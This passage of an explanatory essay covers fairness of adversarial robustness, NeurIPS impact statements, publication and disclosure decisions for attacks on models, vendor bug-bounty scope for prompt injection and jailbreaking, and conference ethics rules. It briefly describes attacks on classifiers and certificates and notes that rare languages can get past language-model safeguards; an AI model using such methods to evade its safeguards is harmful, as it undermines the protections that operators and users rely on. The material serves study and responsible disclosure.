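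Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, did examine groups of people. They measured how far images lie from the nearest decision boundary, using attacks for an upper bound and smoothing for a lower one. Two groups can have equal accuracy and unequal distances, so an ordinary fairness audit would miss the problem. In networks that guess age from photographs in the UTKFace dataset, smoothing found smaller distances for people labelled black and for people aged 40 to 60, in every model tested. People labelled Asian and children under 15 had larger ones. (The researchers themselves call guessing age from faces a flawed task, and used it only to illustrate the measurement.)

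These networks had ordinary training, so the study shows that robustness can differ between groups, not that robust training causes the difference. The study also gives auditors a reason not to rely on certificates alone. Nanda and colleagues compared attacks and smoothing with exact distances for 151 groupings of the data. The attacks agreed with the exact calculation about whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 cases, and smoothing agreed in 101, compared with about 75 expected from guessing.

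An experiment on income data shows the effect of robust training on a sensitive group more directly. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The attacker could alter six numbers in each record, such as age and working hours. A third training method combined adversarial training with a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. The table shows the results for a small neural network. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else, and the gaps are men's rate minus women's, in percentage points.

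| Training | Balanced accuracy: unaltered / attacked | Gap in predictions of high income: unaltered / attacked | Gap in high earners correctly identified, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% / 62.8% | 18.6 / 24.2 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial | 77.5% / 74.2% | 18.3 / 18.9 | 9.9 |
| Adversarial with a limit | 74.3% / 71.1% | 10.0 / 9.6 | −9.8 |

The attack widened the gap between men and women by 5.6 points in the ordinary network, and adversarial training prevented nearly all of that increase. In this case robustness protected women as a group, and accuracy on unaltered records fell by less than one point. Adversarial training left the original gap almost unchanged. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the dataset actually earned that much, so the model was mostly reproducing a difference in the data.

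The limit halved the gap but made high-earning men less likely than high-earning women to be identified correctly. Which outcome is fairer depends on what the prediction is for. The results come from only three runs per method, and the last column varied by about 5 points between runs. The training attack was also weak, because its steps were too small to move any number by more than a third of the nominal budget.

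Whether low robustness harms a group also depends on how the system is used. In the benefits office, claimants whose faces the matcher handles badly are rejected more often and may be easier to impersonate. Under mass surveillance, members of the same group might avoid recognition more easily but also suffer more false matches. Kulynych and colleagues observe that a surveillance system can treat every skin colour equally and still harm everyone's privacy. Equal robustness would make such a system fairer in a narrow sense, but it would not make anyone under surveillance better off.

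### How much do the remedies help?

Researchers have made some progress in reducing the gaps between classes. Xu and colleagues check each class's errors during training. If a class does much worse than average, they give its errors more weight and train on larger perturbations for that class. Extra weight alone did not work well, because it made the class more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. With both changes, accuracy under attack on the worst class rose from 17.3% to 30.5%, while average accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.5 points.

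*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) instead trains a network on the probabilities that a larger robust network assigns to each class. The method, ABSLD, sharpens these probabilities for difficult classes and flattens them for easy ones, so that the smaller network learns the difficult classes harder. The paper compares ABSLD with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, again at a budget of 8/255 and with AutoAttack as the test. RSLAD also trains a network to learn from a larger one but is not designed to treat classes equally.

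| Training method | Unaltered images: average | Worst class | Under attack: average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.0 | 63.9 | 46.4 | 16.8 |
| Xu and colleagues' remedy | 82.3 | 64.6 | 46.5 | 28.1 |
| RSLAD | 82.9 | 66.3 | 51.3 | 25.5 |
| ABSLD | 83.0 | 68.1 | 50.3 | 31.0 |

ABSLD nearly doubled the worst class's accuracy under attack compared with standard adversarial training, and lost only one point of average accuracy on unaltered images. More than half of that improvement came from learning from a larger network, which RSLAD had already used to reach 25.5%. The adjustment for difficult classes added 5.5 points but lowered average accuracy under attack by 1 point. ABSLD's advance over the best earlier remedy for the worst class, which reached 29.5%, is small.

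An attacker still succeeds on 69% of the images in the worst class. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with a hundred classes, ABSLD raised accuracy under attack on the worst tenth of classes from 2.3% to 5.6%. Without an attack, an undefended network correctly classified 86.3% of the images in its worst CIFAR-10 class, 18 points more than ABSLD.

These methods equalise results across the classes that a model predicts, and a face matcher has no class for race or age. To apply them to groups of people, a developer needs to know which group each training image belongs to, as Rivas and Frank did with sex. An agency may be reluctant to collect that information about its claimants, and in some places the law restricts it. The agency could instead ask volunteers to provide the information for a test set, and require the vendor to report accuracy on unaltered images and verified robust accuracy separately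 for each group. It would need a few thousand volunteers per group to detect a 5-point difference reliably, according to the margin-of-error formula given earlier.

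## How do researchers assess the effects of their own work?

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring every paper to include an impact statement describing the work's likely effects on society. Researchers who published an attack or a defence there that year had to state who might gain or lose from it, and other researchers have since tallied the contents of those statements.

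### From impact statement to checklist

The requirement to write a broader impact statement followed a proposal by Brent Hecht and other computer scientists that peer reviewers should consider the downstream consequences of research. Authors had to discuss both positive and negative outcomes, as Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) explain in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers doing theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society.

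The rules for judging the statements were less clear. The conference's FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while its call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. Technical reviewers could flag a paper for a separate group of ethics reviewers to examine. Nanayakkara and colleagues think it plausible that a statement sometimes prompted a flag. If so, authors had a reason not to be too frank, and a bland statement carried little risk. About 9% of submissions had no statement, and their authors had to add one only if the conference accepted the paper.

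The organisers dropped the separate section a year later, saying that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) describes the replacement, a checklist on good research practice on which authors indicated whether they had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. They could put this discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, but authors could fill that page with technical material.

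According to the checklist form for the 2024 conference, reviewers would treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation, and answering "no" or "not applicable" was generally not grounds for rejection. Authors were asked to point out harmful applications to which their work led directly, but not the remote uses of generic methods. For example, a paper on a general training algorithm did not need to mention that the algorithm could help somebody make deepfakes faster. Randomised smoothing is also a generic method, so its developers could reasonably conclude that they did not need to mention surveillance.

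ICML, another leading conference, required an impact statement in 2024. Its instructions provided a ready-made sentence for work with only the familiar consequences of advancing machine learning, so authors could meet the requirement without assessing the effects of their work.

### What the authors of 91 papers wrote

The most detailed study of impact statements on attacks and defences is *Adversarial for Good?*, in which Albert and colleagues examined papers from the 2020 conference. They searched the titles of all accepted papers for fragments such as "adversar", "robust", "poison", "steal" and "attack". The search found 154 papers, and they kept the 91 they judged to be about attempts to interfere with a model. They left out papers about attacks on the privacy of training data.

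All four researchers first read most of the 16 papers the conference had selected as spotlights, and turned the themes they noticed into a list of questions. All four then answered the questions for each spotlight paper, while two randomly assigned members of the team separately answered them for each of the other 75 papers. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion. They dropped one question, whether a statement assumed that technology is neutral, because they could not answer it reliably.

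Of the 91 papers, 88 had a statement. The other three had a comment that the work was theoretical or had no foreseeable consequences for society. The table shows what the team found in the 88 statements. One statement could contain several of the items in the table.

| Content of the statement | Number out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work | 58 |
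| Gave specific examples of future uses | 36 |
| Cited other work | 28 |
| Discussed limitations of the paper | 22 |
| Mentioned no negative impact | 43 |
| Mentioned a security risk | 23 |
| Mentioned other harms to society | 13 |
| Mentioned harms of a wider field, such as computer vision | 13 |
| Mentioned environmental harm | 5 |
| Considered the ethics of doing the research | 5 |

The security risk authors mentioned most often was that somebody would misuse a published attack. Few discussed other effects, such as what might happen to people if a defence worked.

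The low figure for research ethics surprised Albert and colleagues, because experiments in this field usually take a lot of computing power and some involve human participants. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example of good practice. A team wanted to know whether an attacker could recover private data from a trained model. They planted invented private records in the training data and tried to recover those, so the experiment exposed no real person's information.

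Albert and colleagues also looked for two assumptions about values. They judged that 62 of the 73 statements they could classify (85%) treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the system was for, and that the other 11 did not. They could not classify another 15. On the assumption that attackers are bad and defenders are good, they could classify 46 statements, of which 38 (83%) made the assumption and eight rejected it. They could not classify the remaining 42.

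The team also recorded who funded the research. Of the 91 papers, 32 had military funding, 60 had other government funding and 28 had industry funding, with some overlap. Authors generally did not discuss how this funding might affect the impact of their work. This seems a serious omission, because a military funder is one of the likelier users of a robust model. Albert and colleagues add that it would be too simple to conclude that military funding leads directly to offensive technology.

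### How far can the counts be trusted?

The counts of what authors wrote are more reliable than the counts of what they assumed. Anyone can check whether a statement mentions environmental harm, but deciding that its author values robustness in every context often means inferring a view from what the statement leaves out. Somebody who writes that robust models will make self-driving cars safer may never have thought about police cameras, or may have considered them irrelevant to a paper about road signs. Albert and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty by making their conclusion conditional on the statements accurately reflecting their authors' values.

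The coders also had a stake in the answer. Three of the four had co-written papers in favour of attacks that protect the public, and the study argues that the field's values hold back such work. The coders do not report how often they disagreed before discussion, which would have helped outsiders judge how clear the categories were.

Selecting papers by title also caused errors. The filter missed *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020), a paper on certificates from the same conference, because its title contains none of the search terms. This is unfortunate because the paper's statement is unusually self-critical and more than three times the conference's average length. But the final list includes some theoretical papers on bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. The "adversary" in these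 papers is often just a mathematical way of allowing the rewards to follow any pattern.

The figures are weak evidence about certified robustness in particular. Judging by their titles, only about one in ten of the 91 papers concerned certificates or provable defences, and the study does not report attack and defence papers separately. It also counted only what appeared in the impact statement, and authors sometimes put an important social limitation in the technical part of a paper. For example, Zargarbashi and colleagues noted, when defining their certificate that needs less computation, that its guarantee does not hold separately for each class or group.

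### Are other fields more careful?

Statements from the whole conference suggest that researchers in adversarial machine learning were not unusual. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers and found that they averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. They counted 10% of papers as opting out, for example by writing "not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applied papers.

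Their estimate that 90% of papers engaged with the task is probably too high. They counted every statement longer than 60 words as an attempt and read only the 361 shorter ones, so a longer statement that only repeated the paper's conclusions would still have counted. Among the statements on attacks and defences, whose content coders did examine, only a third went beyond conclusions and future work.

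Ashurst and colleagues also counted words to see how positive the statements were. Synonyms of "positive" occurred 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation". They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any of these words. Counts of particular topics are easier to interpret. "Medical" occurred 238 times. "Surveillance" occurred 79 times, so at most 4% of the statements used it.

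Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements in random order and grouped them by theme. The most common theme was efficiency (30% of statements), followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%), and privacy (19%). Efficiency is mainly a technical quality, and authors often did not explain whom it would benefit. Authors presented robustness as an advantage of their work, or its absence as a limitation. This result, from a separate group of coders, fits the finding that most authors in the adversarial field treated robustness as good in itself.

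Lent and colleagues later reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language models, a field without the same requirement. They looked for ethical discussion anywhere in each paper, starting with any ethics section and ending with a search for the word itself, and found none in 41 of the 80. Misuse came up in 37% of the papers, and none reported warning an affected company before publication.

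At NeurIPS, where a statement was compulsory, 97% of the papers on attacks and defences had one, whereas about half of the language papers discussed ethics. But only 25% of the NeurIPS papers raised a security risk in their statements, while 37% of the language papers raised misuse. The requirement clearly led more researchers to write something, but it does not seem to have made them more likely to consider misuse. However, the papers come from different years, and the review of the language papers covered more of the text.

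Lent and colleagues also identify a harm in the narrow choice of languages studied. English appeared in 97% of the papers, and only one paper studied a language with truly scarce data, Tibetan. Other researchers have found that attackers can use such languages to get past a language model's safeguards, so testing only in English may leave a weakness that affects everyone. But some minority-language communities expect researchers to ask before using their language in experiments.

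### Statements side by side

Researchers can describe the same kind of work very differently in their individual statements. The smoothing paper by Mohapatra and colleagues presents a way to certify larger regions around an input. In their statement, they call progress on certification a potential "double-edged sword", because people may conclude from a guarantee that a system is ready for use. They explain that a model can be highly robust and consistently wrong, and that having some guarantees does not make it safe to deploy. Five years later, the paper that warned of "security theater" made much the same argument at greater length.

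The statement also shows how hard it is for researchers to see their own work as an outsider would. Mohapatra and colleagues hope that guarantees will lead to wider adoption of deep learning, then warn of wide and premature adoption in self-driving cars and air traffic control. They list video surveillance among the tasks that robust models could make more reliable and less tiring for staff, but don't mention the people being watched. They also describe unfairness as a problem outside the scope of robustness. Yet in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, dated the same year, members of the same group found that smoothing itself can make a model much less accurate on some classes than on others.

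Other researchers did treat surveillance as a danger. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote one group who developed a way to make neural network devices cheaper and warned that this could worsen heavy surveillance and breaches of privacy. Their warning is more useful than a general one because it explains how the harm would come about. Another group described the benefits of their work on reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good results), but added that any such method might have military uses. That is true, but it gives a reader no way to tell whether this method is more dangerous than others.

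Lent and colleagues found that claims that the work carried no risk were more common in defence papers than in attack papers. Some authors wrote that the public was unlikely to misuse a defence, and others that misuse was impossible. One group, however, warned that attackers could study its defence to find a way around it. Huang and colleagues' later experiments with malware suggest that this warning was reasonable.

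### The case for publishing an attack

Researchers who publish an attack cannot easily claim that it has no harmful use. In the impact statement of *Et Tu Certifications*, Andrew Cullen's team accept that attacks like theirs can harm society. They defend publication as customary, writing that attacks on machine learning are always published openly and that computer security researchers agree that responsible disclosure of attacks is crucial to improving security.

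In the paper's discussion section, Cullen's team also argue that if defenders ignore a possible attack, any security they think they have is illusory. They point out that this way of thinking led researchers to discover data poisoning, model theft and transfer attacks, which are designed on one model and used against another. They claim defenders can now protect against all three.

The appeal to custom is weak, because the fact that researchers usually publish attacks does not show that publication does more good than harm. The word "always" is also hard to justify, since companies and armies have good reasons to keep some attacks secret. Responsible disclosure normally includes warning whoever is responsible for the vulnerable product, but randomised smoothing is a public method with no single supplier to warn.

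The argument about consequences is better, but the claim that defenders can now protect against these attacks is too strong. Knowing about an attack lets people work on a defence but doesn't guarantee that they will find one. For example, one transfer attack nearly always evaded Huang and colleagues' smoothed malware detector.

There is still a good case for publishing this attack. It gives attackers little new power, and the paper suggests a precaution that deployers can take immediately: releasing only the predicted class. The attack also gives researchers a better way to measure how close certificates come to a model's true limits. These reasons depend on the details of the attack, and the impact statement includes only the last one.

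### What can authors foresee?

Authors have little reason to examine their work's effects closely in an impact statement. They want reviewers to accept the paper, and a frank account of possible harms may cause trouble, which a short, optimistic statement rarely does. Ashurst and colleagues note that the 2020 rules set no standard of quality and in many ways rewarded minimal effort. In a survey they cite, the vast majority of researchers had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% had asked anyone outside the team for help.

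Employers may influence the statements too. About 13% of the papers had at least one author from Google, and a third had authors from both universities and companies. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that researchers may focus on minor risks, or on risks that do not threaten their own organisation. They do not test this. The average opt-out rate was slightly lower for papers written entirely by company staff (7%) than for those written entirely at universities (11%), although there were few all-company papers.

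Even conscientious authors may not know enough to predict the effects of their work. Somebody who tests a new defence on CIFAR-10 has no particular customer in mind and may never learn who uses the method. Authors also usually don't consult the people a system might harm, which can leave the discussion abstract. A protester or a benefits claimant might think of consequences that a machine learning researcher would miss.

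Some teams have done much better. The paper on GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, had the longest impact statement of 2020, at 4,337 words. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the co-authors had worked mainly on this analysis. It listed phishing and fraudulent student essays as possible misuses, and people later used language models for both. But the GPT-3 team was assessing a particular model that it had built and could test. The developer of a general defence has less evidence to work from, and few academic teams can assign several people to an impact statement.

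### Checking predictions against events

One accurate prediction does not show that impact statements work, since many others may have been wrong. Albert et al., Ashurst et al., Nanayakkara et al. and Lent et al. all analyse what authors wrote, so none of these studies compares the predictions with what happened later.

The warning by Mohapatra and colleagues shows how difficult that comparison would be. They feared that guarantees would lead to wide and premature adoption in safety-critical systems. This does not appear to have happened so far, since certificates are probably still rare, but the warning might have made some developers more careful.

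A follow-up study could start from Ashurst and colleagues' public collection of statements from 2020. The 88 statements on attacks and defences probably contain about 15,000 words, so reading them would take a few hours at most. Researchers would first pick out the predictions that are specific enough to be proved wrong. "Attackers could misuse this method" would not qualify, because no later event could disprove it. They would then look for evidence of each predicted effect, and for harms that the statements did not predict.

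Finding evidence would take the most work in a study of a defence paper's effects on society. A researcher can trace which later papers cite a defence, but companies seldom disclose which defences their products contain, and attackers do not publish their sources. Such a study would probably work best for methods with public code and known users, such as the tools that alter photographs to protect them from face recognition. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effects of one paper from those of dozens of similar ones.

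For now, impact statements are better evidence of the harms researchers thought of and felt able to mention than of the harms their work will cause. Conferences could make them more useful by asking first for effects that authors can measure. Researchers who propose a defence can report its accuracy for each class, how much computation it needs and which attacks it fails to stop. This information would help a benefits agency choose between two face matchers more than a sentence about possible misuse would.

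## How can one decide what to publish and what to withhold?

Someone who discovers how to fool a model, or how to stop others from fooling it, can publish everything, publish part of it, tell only the people affected, or tell nobody. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for making this choice, which weighs how much publishing a result would help people misuse it against how much it would help others prevent the misuse. The framework covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents. It also leaves out the general benefits of open science, such as faster progress, which might still justify publishing a result that slightly reduces security.

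### What helps attackers and what helps defenders

Publication matters less if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Researchers sometimes also justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten groups have found the same attack and each thinks its own paper makes no difference, all ten will publish. But a group that holds back while the other nine publish has prevented no misuse. The advice therefore suits a conference or a large laboratory, which can set a rule for many researchers, better than it suits a single team.

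Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". A fraudster who relies on wigs is probably below it, and a well-funded state laboratory may be above it. The range depends on what the researcher releases. An idea helps highly skilled attackers, working code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps those who cannot afford to train their own. A researcher who worries about less skilled attackers can publish the paper and withhold the code for a time.

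Defenders benefit from a publication if they would not have found the result themselves and can do something about it. Whether they can act on it depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and whether it can spread. A company can fix a flaw in its website by changing the code once, but fixing a flaw in a common type of door lock requires every building owner to act. Knowledge can also be more useful to one side than the other. For example, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps someone build a bomb but doesn't help anyone design a bunker.

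The decision to publish a flaw depends heavily on whether it can be fixed. Suppose, in an invented example, that attackers have a 3% chance each month of discovering a flaw by themselves. If the finder says nothing, there is a 31% chance that attackers will discover it within a year, which would expose all users. If the finder warns the vendor and publishes after 95% of users have installed a fix, only 5% are exposed. If no fix is possible, publication exposes everyone at once, so silence looks safer.

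### Why software norms may not carry over

Researchers who find flaws in software usually publish them after giving the vendor time to respond. Shevlane and Dafoe think this often improves security. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the same flaw on their own, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

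Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. He wrote that the only simple and completely effective remedy was to give up master keys. Locksmiths, who had a more secretive tradition, called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had borrowed arguments from software security without checking whether they applied to AI. One example was Grover, a model that a university team built to generate fake news for research. The team argued for releasing it because attackers could easily build their own and defenders needed a model to study.

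Shevlane and Dafoe object that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices. A detector for synthetic speech would have to monitor ordinary calls, and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also adapt to detectors. When the Grover team removed the articles that its detector had caught, the rest were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They give examples but do not try to measure the fraction.

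Their objection only partly applies to adversarial examples. In their cases, attackers use AI against people or social practices. An adversarial example targets the model itself, which its owner can replace centrally. But the replacement will also have adversarial examples, because no known training method removes them all. In this respect, the weakness is more like the master-key flaw than an ordinary software bug.

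### Applying the factors to certificates

Shevlane and Dafoe do not discuss certificates, so the following application of their factors is not theirs.

A tighter certification method proves larger radii for the same model. Attackers are unlikely to invent one, but they would gain little from reading about it. An attacker with a copy of the model can already guide an attack with very rough radii, as Qu and colleagues did with eight noisy copies per image. Deployers would gain more, since few have the staff to develop such a method themselves. The benefit would spread slowly, because many deployers would have to retrain a model or pay for extra computation. Publication would still help defenders more than attackers, so researchers should publish the method with its code.

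This conclusion assumes that the model deserves protection. If a police force uses face recognition to track protesters, the police are the ones misusing the technology, and a better defence helps them. A certification method changes little here, because no current certificate covers a mask or patterned glasses. A method for recognising partly covered faces is more worrying, because many police forces that could not have invented it could run published code, and protesters would have no easy countermeasure. Researchers who develop such a method have a good reason to withhold the trained model, and perhaps to choose another project.

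The decision to publish is harder for the certification-aware attack by Andrew Cullen's team, which uses published radii to find smaller alterations. Its central step is simple geometry, and a separate group published related attacks in 2023, so other skilled people could probably have discovered it. Using it requires a copy of the model, or a good substitute, and some experience with gradient-based attacks, which most fraudsters lack but some malware authors and states have. Their gain would be modest, since the attack makes alterations only slightly smaller and saves some time.

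Defenders can partly protect themselves by releasing only the predicted class. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do this for all users at once, but it does little for a product that runs on customers' computers. Few deployed systems seem to issue certificates, so most designers can take this precaution before they have a vulnerable system to fix. For these reasons, publishing the attack was probably right. Releasing the code is also reasonable, because less skilled attackers would still need the model, and other researchers need the code to check the results.

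A deployed model's certificates describe only that system. An attacker without the model would need many queries to reconstruct them, as Qu and colleagues' attack shows. Most outsiders could not use the radii to improve the model either. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar contrast drawn by the legal scholar Peter Swire. Open-source programmers publish their code partly because outsiders find and report mistakes in it, but an army that published a map of its landmines would learn very little in return.

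The certified radii of a benefits agency's face matcher could help an attacker find its weak points, so the agency should show them only to its own staff and to auditors. Restricting access to the radii does not help if the model itself is public.

### Whom can a researcher notify?

Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a weakness before publishing it, on an agreed schedule. The vendor gets time to prepare a fix, and the publication date gives it a reason not to delay. This approach suits weaknesses in a particular product. For example, the people who found the flaw in Cylance's antivirus product had one company to tell, and that company could change the product.

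Adversarial examples affect nearly every image classifier. A researcher with a new general attack would have to notify thousands of organisations, most of which do not say publicly what models they use, and none could issue a patch that removes the weakness. A vendor could train its model on examples of the new attack, but this would take time, would probably lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and might not stop the next variation. Disclosing an attack on randomised smoothing would raise the same problems, since no company owns the method.

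USENIX, which runs a leading computer security conference, suggests reporting weaknesses that affect many organisations through a coordinating body such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If no patch exists, the coordinator can still pass on a warning, which is most useful if it includes a precaution that deployers can take at once, such as hiding vote shares or sending uncertain cases to a person.

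Even a researcher who knows which company to contact may find no way to report the problem. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research company Gartner. Of these vendors, 36% had no public channel for reporting a weakness, 40% paid rewards for valid reports, 16% accepted reports under a formal policy without paying, and the other 8% gave only a contact address.

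Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned weaknesses specific to AI. Companies that build large general-purpose models did best, with 48% mentioning them and only 8% lacking a channel. Among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel. A team that builds its own classifier may well use one of those platforms.

The table shows how often the policies put particular problems in or out of scope.

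| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model through its outputs | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoned training data | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting around a model's safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by a model | 1 | 6 |

Most of the policies that mentioned adversarial examples accepted reports of them. But there were only five mentions, so at most 2% of the 264 vendors stated a position on them. Microsoft described adversarial perturbations as inputs that reliably produce a highly unexpected output. This definition sets no perturbation budget, so patterned glasses could qualify as easily as a change to a few pixels.

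A company whose policy does not mention AI may still address AI flaws. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has such a policy but has fixed prompt injection flaws. They also could not examine private reward programmes or internal testing. An unstated policy is still an obstacle for a researcher deciding whether to report something. Among policies that mentioned AI, 67% offered some protection from legal action, compared with 18% of the others. Without such protection, a researcher who probes a commercial face matcher risks a lawsuit.

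Some vendors' reasons for refusing reports support Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about patching. OpenAI excluded model security issues from its reward programme because they are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google said that a complete remedy for jailbreaking may be infeasible. Piao and colleagues conclude that vendors are selling products they admit they may never be able to fix, at least directly. They also describe a research team that told several companies that a single invisible character could mislead their language-processing models. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

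It may also be unclear which company is responsible, because many products rely on another supplier's model and the researcher often cannot tell whose. Piao and colleagues recommend that the product's vendor either forward reports to the supplier or say publicly which models it uses. They also want every vendor to publish at least an email address. A benefits agency buying a face matcher could go further with a contract that requires the vendor to accept reports of adversarial examples and answer them within a fixed time.

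### Ethics rules at conferences

Conferences can influence what researchers publish because they can reject a paper. For its 2026 security conference, USENIX required every paper to include an appendix of up to one page on ethics. By default, the appendix had to contain a stakeholder analysis, which covers four matters:

1. Authors list everyone whom the research or its publication might affect, including companies, society at large and the research team itself.
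2. For each group, they consider possible harms and violations of rights. The suggested starting point is the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for research on information technology.
3. They explain what they did to reduce these harms and which harms remain.
4. They justify the decision to do the research and, separately, the decision to publish it.

The rules state that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. They also state that researchers should report a weakness to the responsible party as soon as they discover it, unless they have convincing reasons to wait. The conference could reject a paper if its authors had neither reported the weakness promptly nor had convincing reasons to wait. Authors normally had to share their code with reviewers, but could withhold it to stop people from using an attack before defences were in place.

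USENIX advises authors not to rely on what earlier papers did. Cullen's team defended publishing its attack partly by saying that researchers always publish such attacks, and would have needed a better argument under USENIX's rules.

A stakeholder analysis can also identify people whom Shevlane and Dafoe's framework might miss. The developer of a more robust face recognition model could easily treat everyone who tries to fool it as an attacker. If the developer has to list everyone affected, the list should include protesters and any group for whom the model is less accurate. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) concentrates on identifying stakeholders, the first step of the analysis, and gives worked examples from its authors' own laboratory.

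USENIX strongly encourages the ethics appendix in its call for papers for 2027 but no longer requires it. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every submission, and the conference may reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX expects most papers to need only a brief analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on research with new or substantial risks. The NeurIPS machine learning conference had similarly dropped its separate impact statement after a year.

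*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) describes some difficulties with compulsory ethics sections. When USENIX first required them, for its 2025 conference, many authors did not notice the change, and more than 20% of papers were rejected in the first round, mainly because they lacked the section. Several of the 20 researchers interviewed for the paper warned that too much regulation would encourage empty compliance, such as asking a language model to write the section.

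The four leading security conferences also follow different procedures. At USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS, reviewers can refer a paper to a research ethics committee. One or two committee members then question the authors and make a recommendation, but the programme chairs decide. At ACM CCS, the chairs for each subject area do this work. Hantke and colleagues propose a shared body to coordinate the rules, which would make it harder for authors to avoid scrutiny by choosing a different conference.

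The Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, universities and civil society groups, made broader recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It asked researchers to report more about their work and to discuss its likely consequences openly. It asked research leaders to review risks early in a project and to praise colleagues who identify them. It also recommended that conferences consider these consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for papers with serious risks.

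These recommendations overlap with the USENIX rules but differ in timing and incentives. USENIX advises authors to think about ethics early, but its reviewers see the work only after it is finished. A research leader can change a project while it is still easy to change. Authors gain little from being frank in impact statements, and praising people who identify risks addresses this problem. Neither set of recommendations covers how to weigh a benefit to defenders against a benefit to attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors are more useful for that, and authors could work through them in the last step of a stakeholder analysis.

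### Controlling use as well as publication

Withholding research is a crude way to prevent misuse, since it also deprives people who would use the work well. Sometimes a company can instead limit who gets a particular capability. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the weights of its larger GPT-2 language models to anyone outside the company. In contrast, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to release a model called Astra but initially offer its most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers.

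Albert, Penney and colleagues warned in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that defences can help a state suppress dissent. They look for remedies in efforts to restrain the commercial spyware industry, which sells governments tools for breaking into telephones. Governments have used these tools against journalists and activists as well as criminals. Albert, Penney and colleagues want vendors of machine learning systems to consider human rights when they design products and choose customers.

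Such checks are usually called human rights due diligence. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), a company should assess how its activities could affect people's rights, act on what it finds, monitor whether its measures work, and report on them. A face recognition vendor could examine a police force's record before a sale, prohibit the identification of peaceful protesters in the contract, and stop providing updates if the force broke the terms. Control over updates gives the vendor some influence after the sale, because an unmaintained model becomes easier to fool as people learn its weaknesses.

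The spyware industry also shows that voluntary checks may achieve little. NSO Group, an Israeli company, announced a human rights policy in 2019. In 2021 the US government restricted exports to the company, saying that it had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it to target journalists, activists and others. A vendor loses money when it refuses a customer, and outsiders seldom learn about the sales it makes. Such checks can't cover publicly available defences, because a police force can download a robustness toolkit without dealing with a vendor.

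Export law gives public authorities a say in some of these decisions. The European Union's regulation on dual-use exports, revised in 2021, covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It has special provisions for cyber-surveillance items, defined as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. Even if such a product is not on the EU's control list, a company needs a licence to export it once the authorities have told it that the buyer may use the product for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A company that discovers such a risk through its own checks must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

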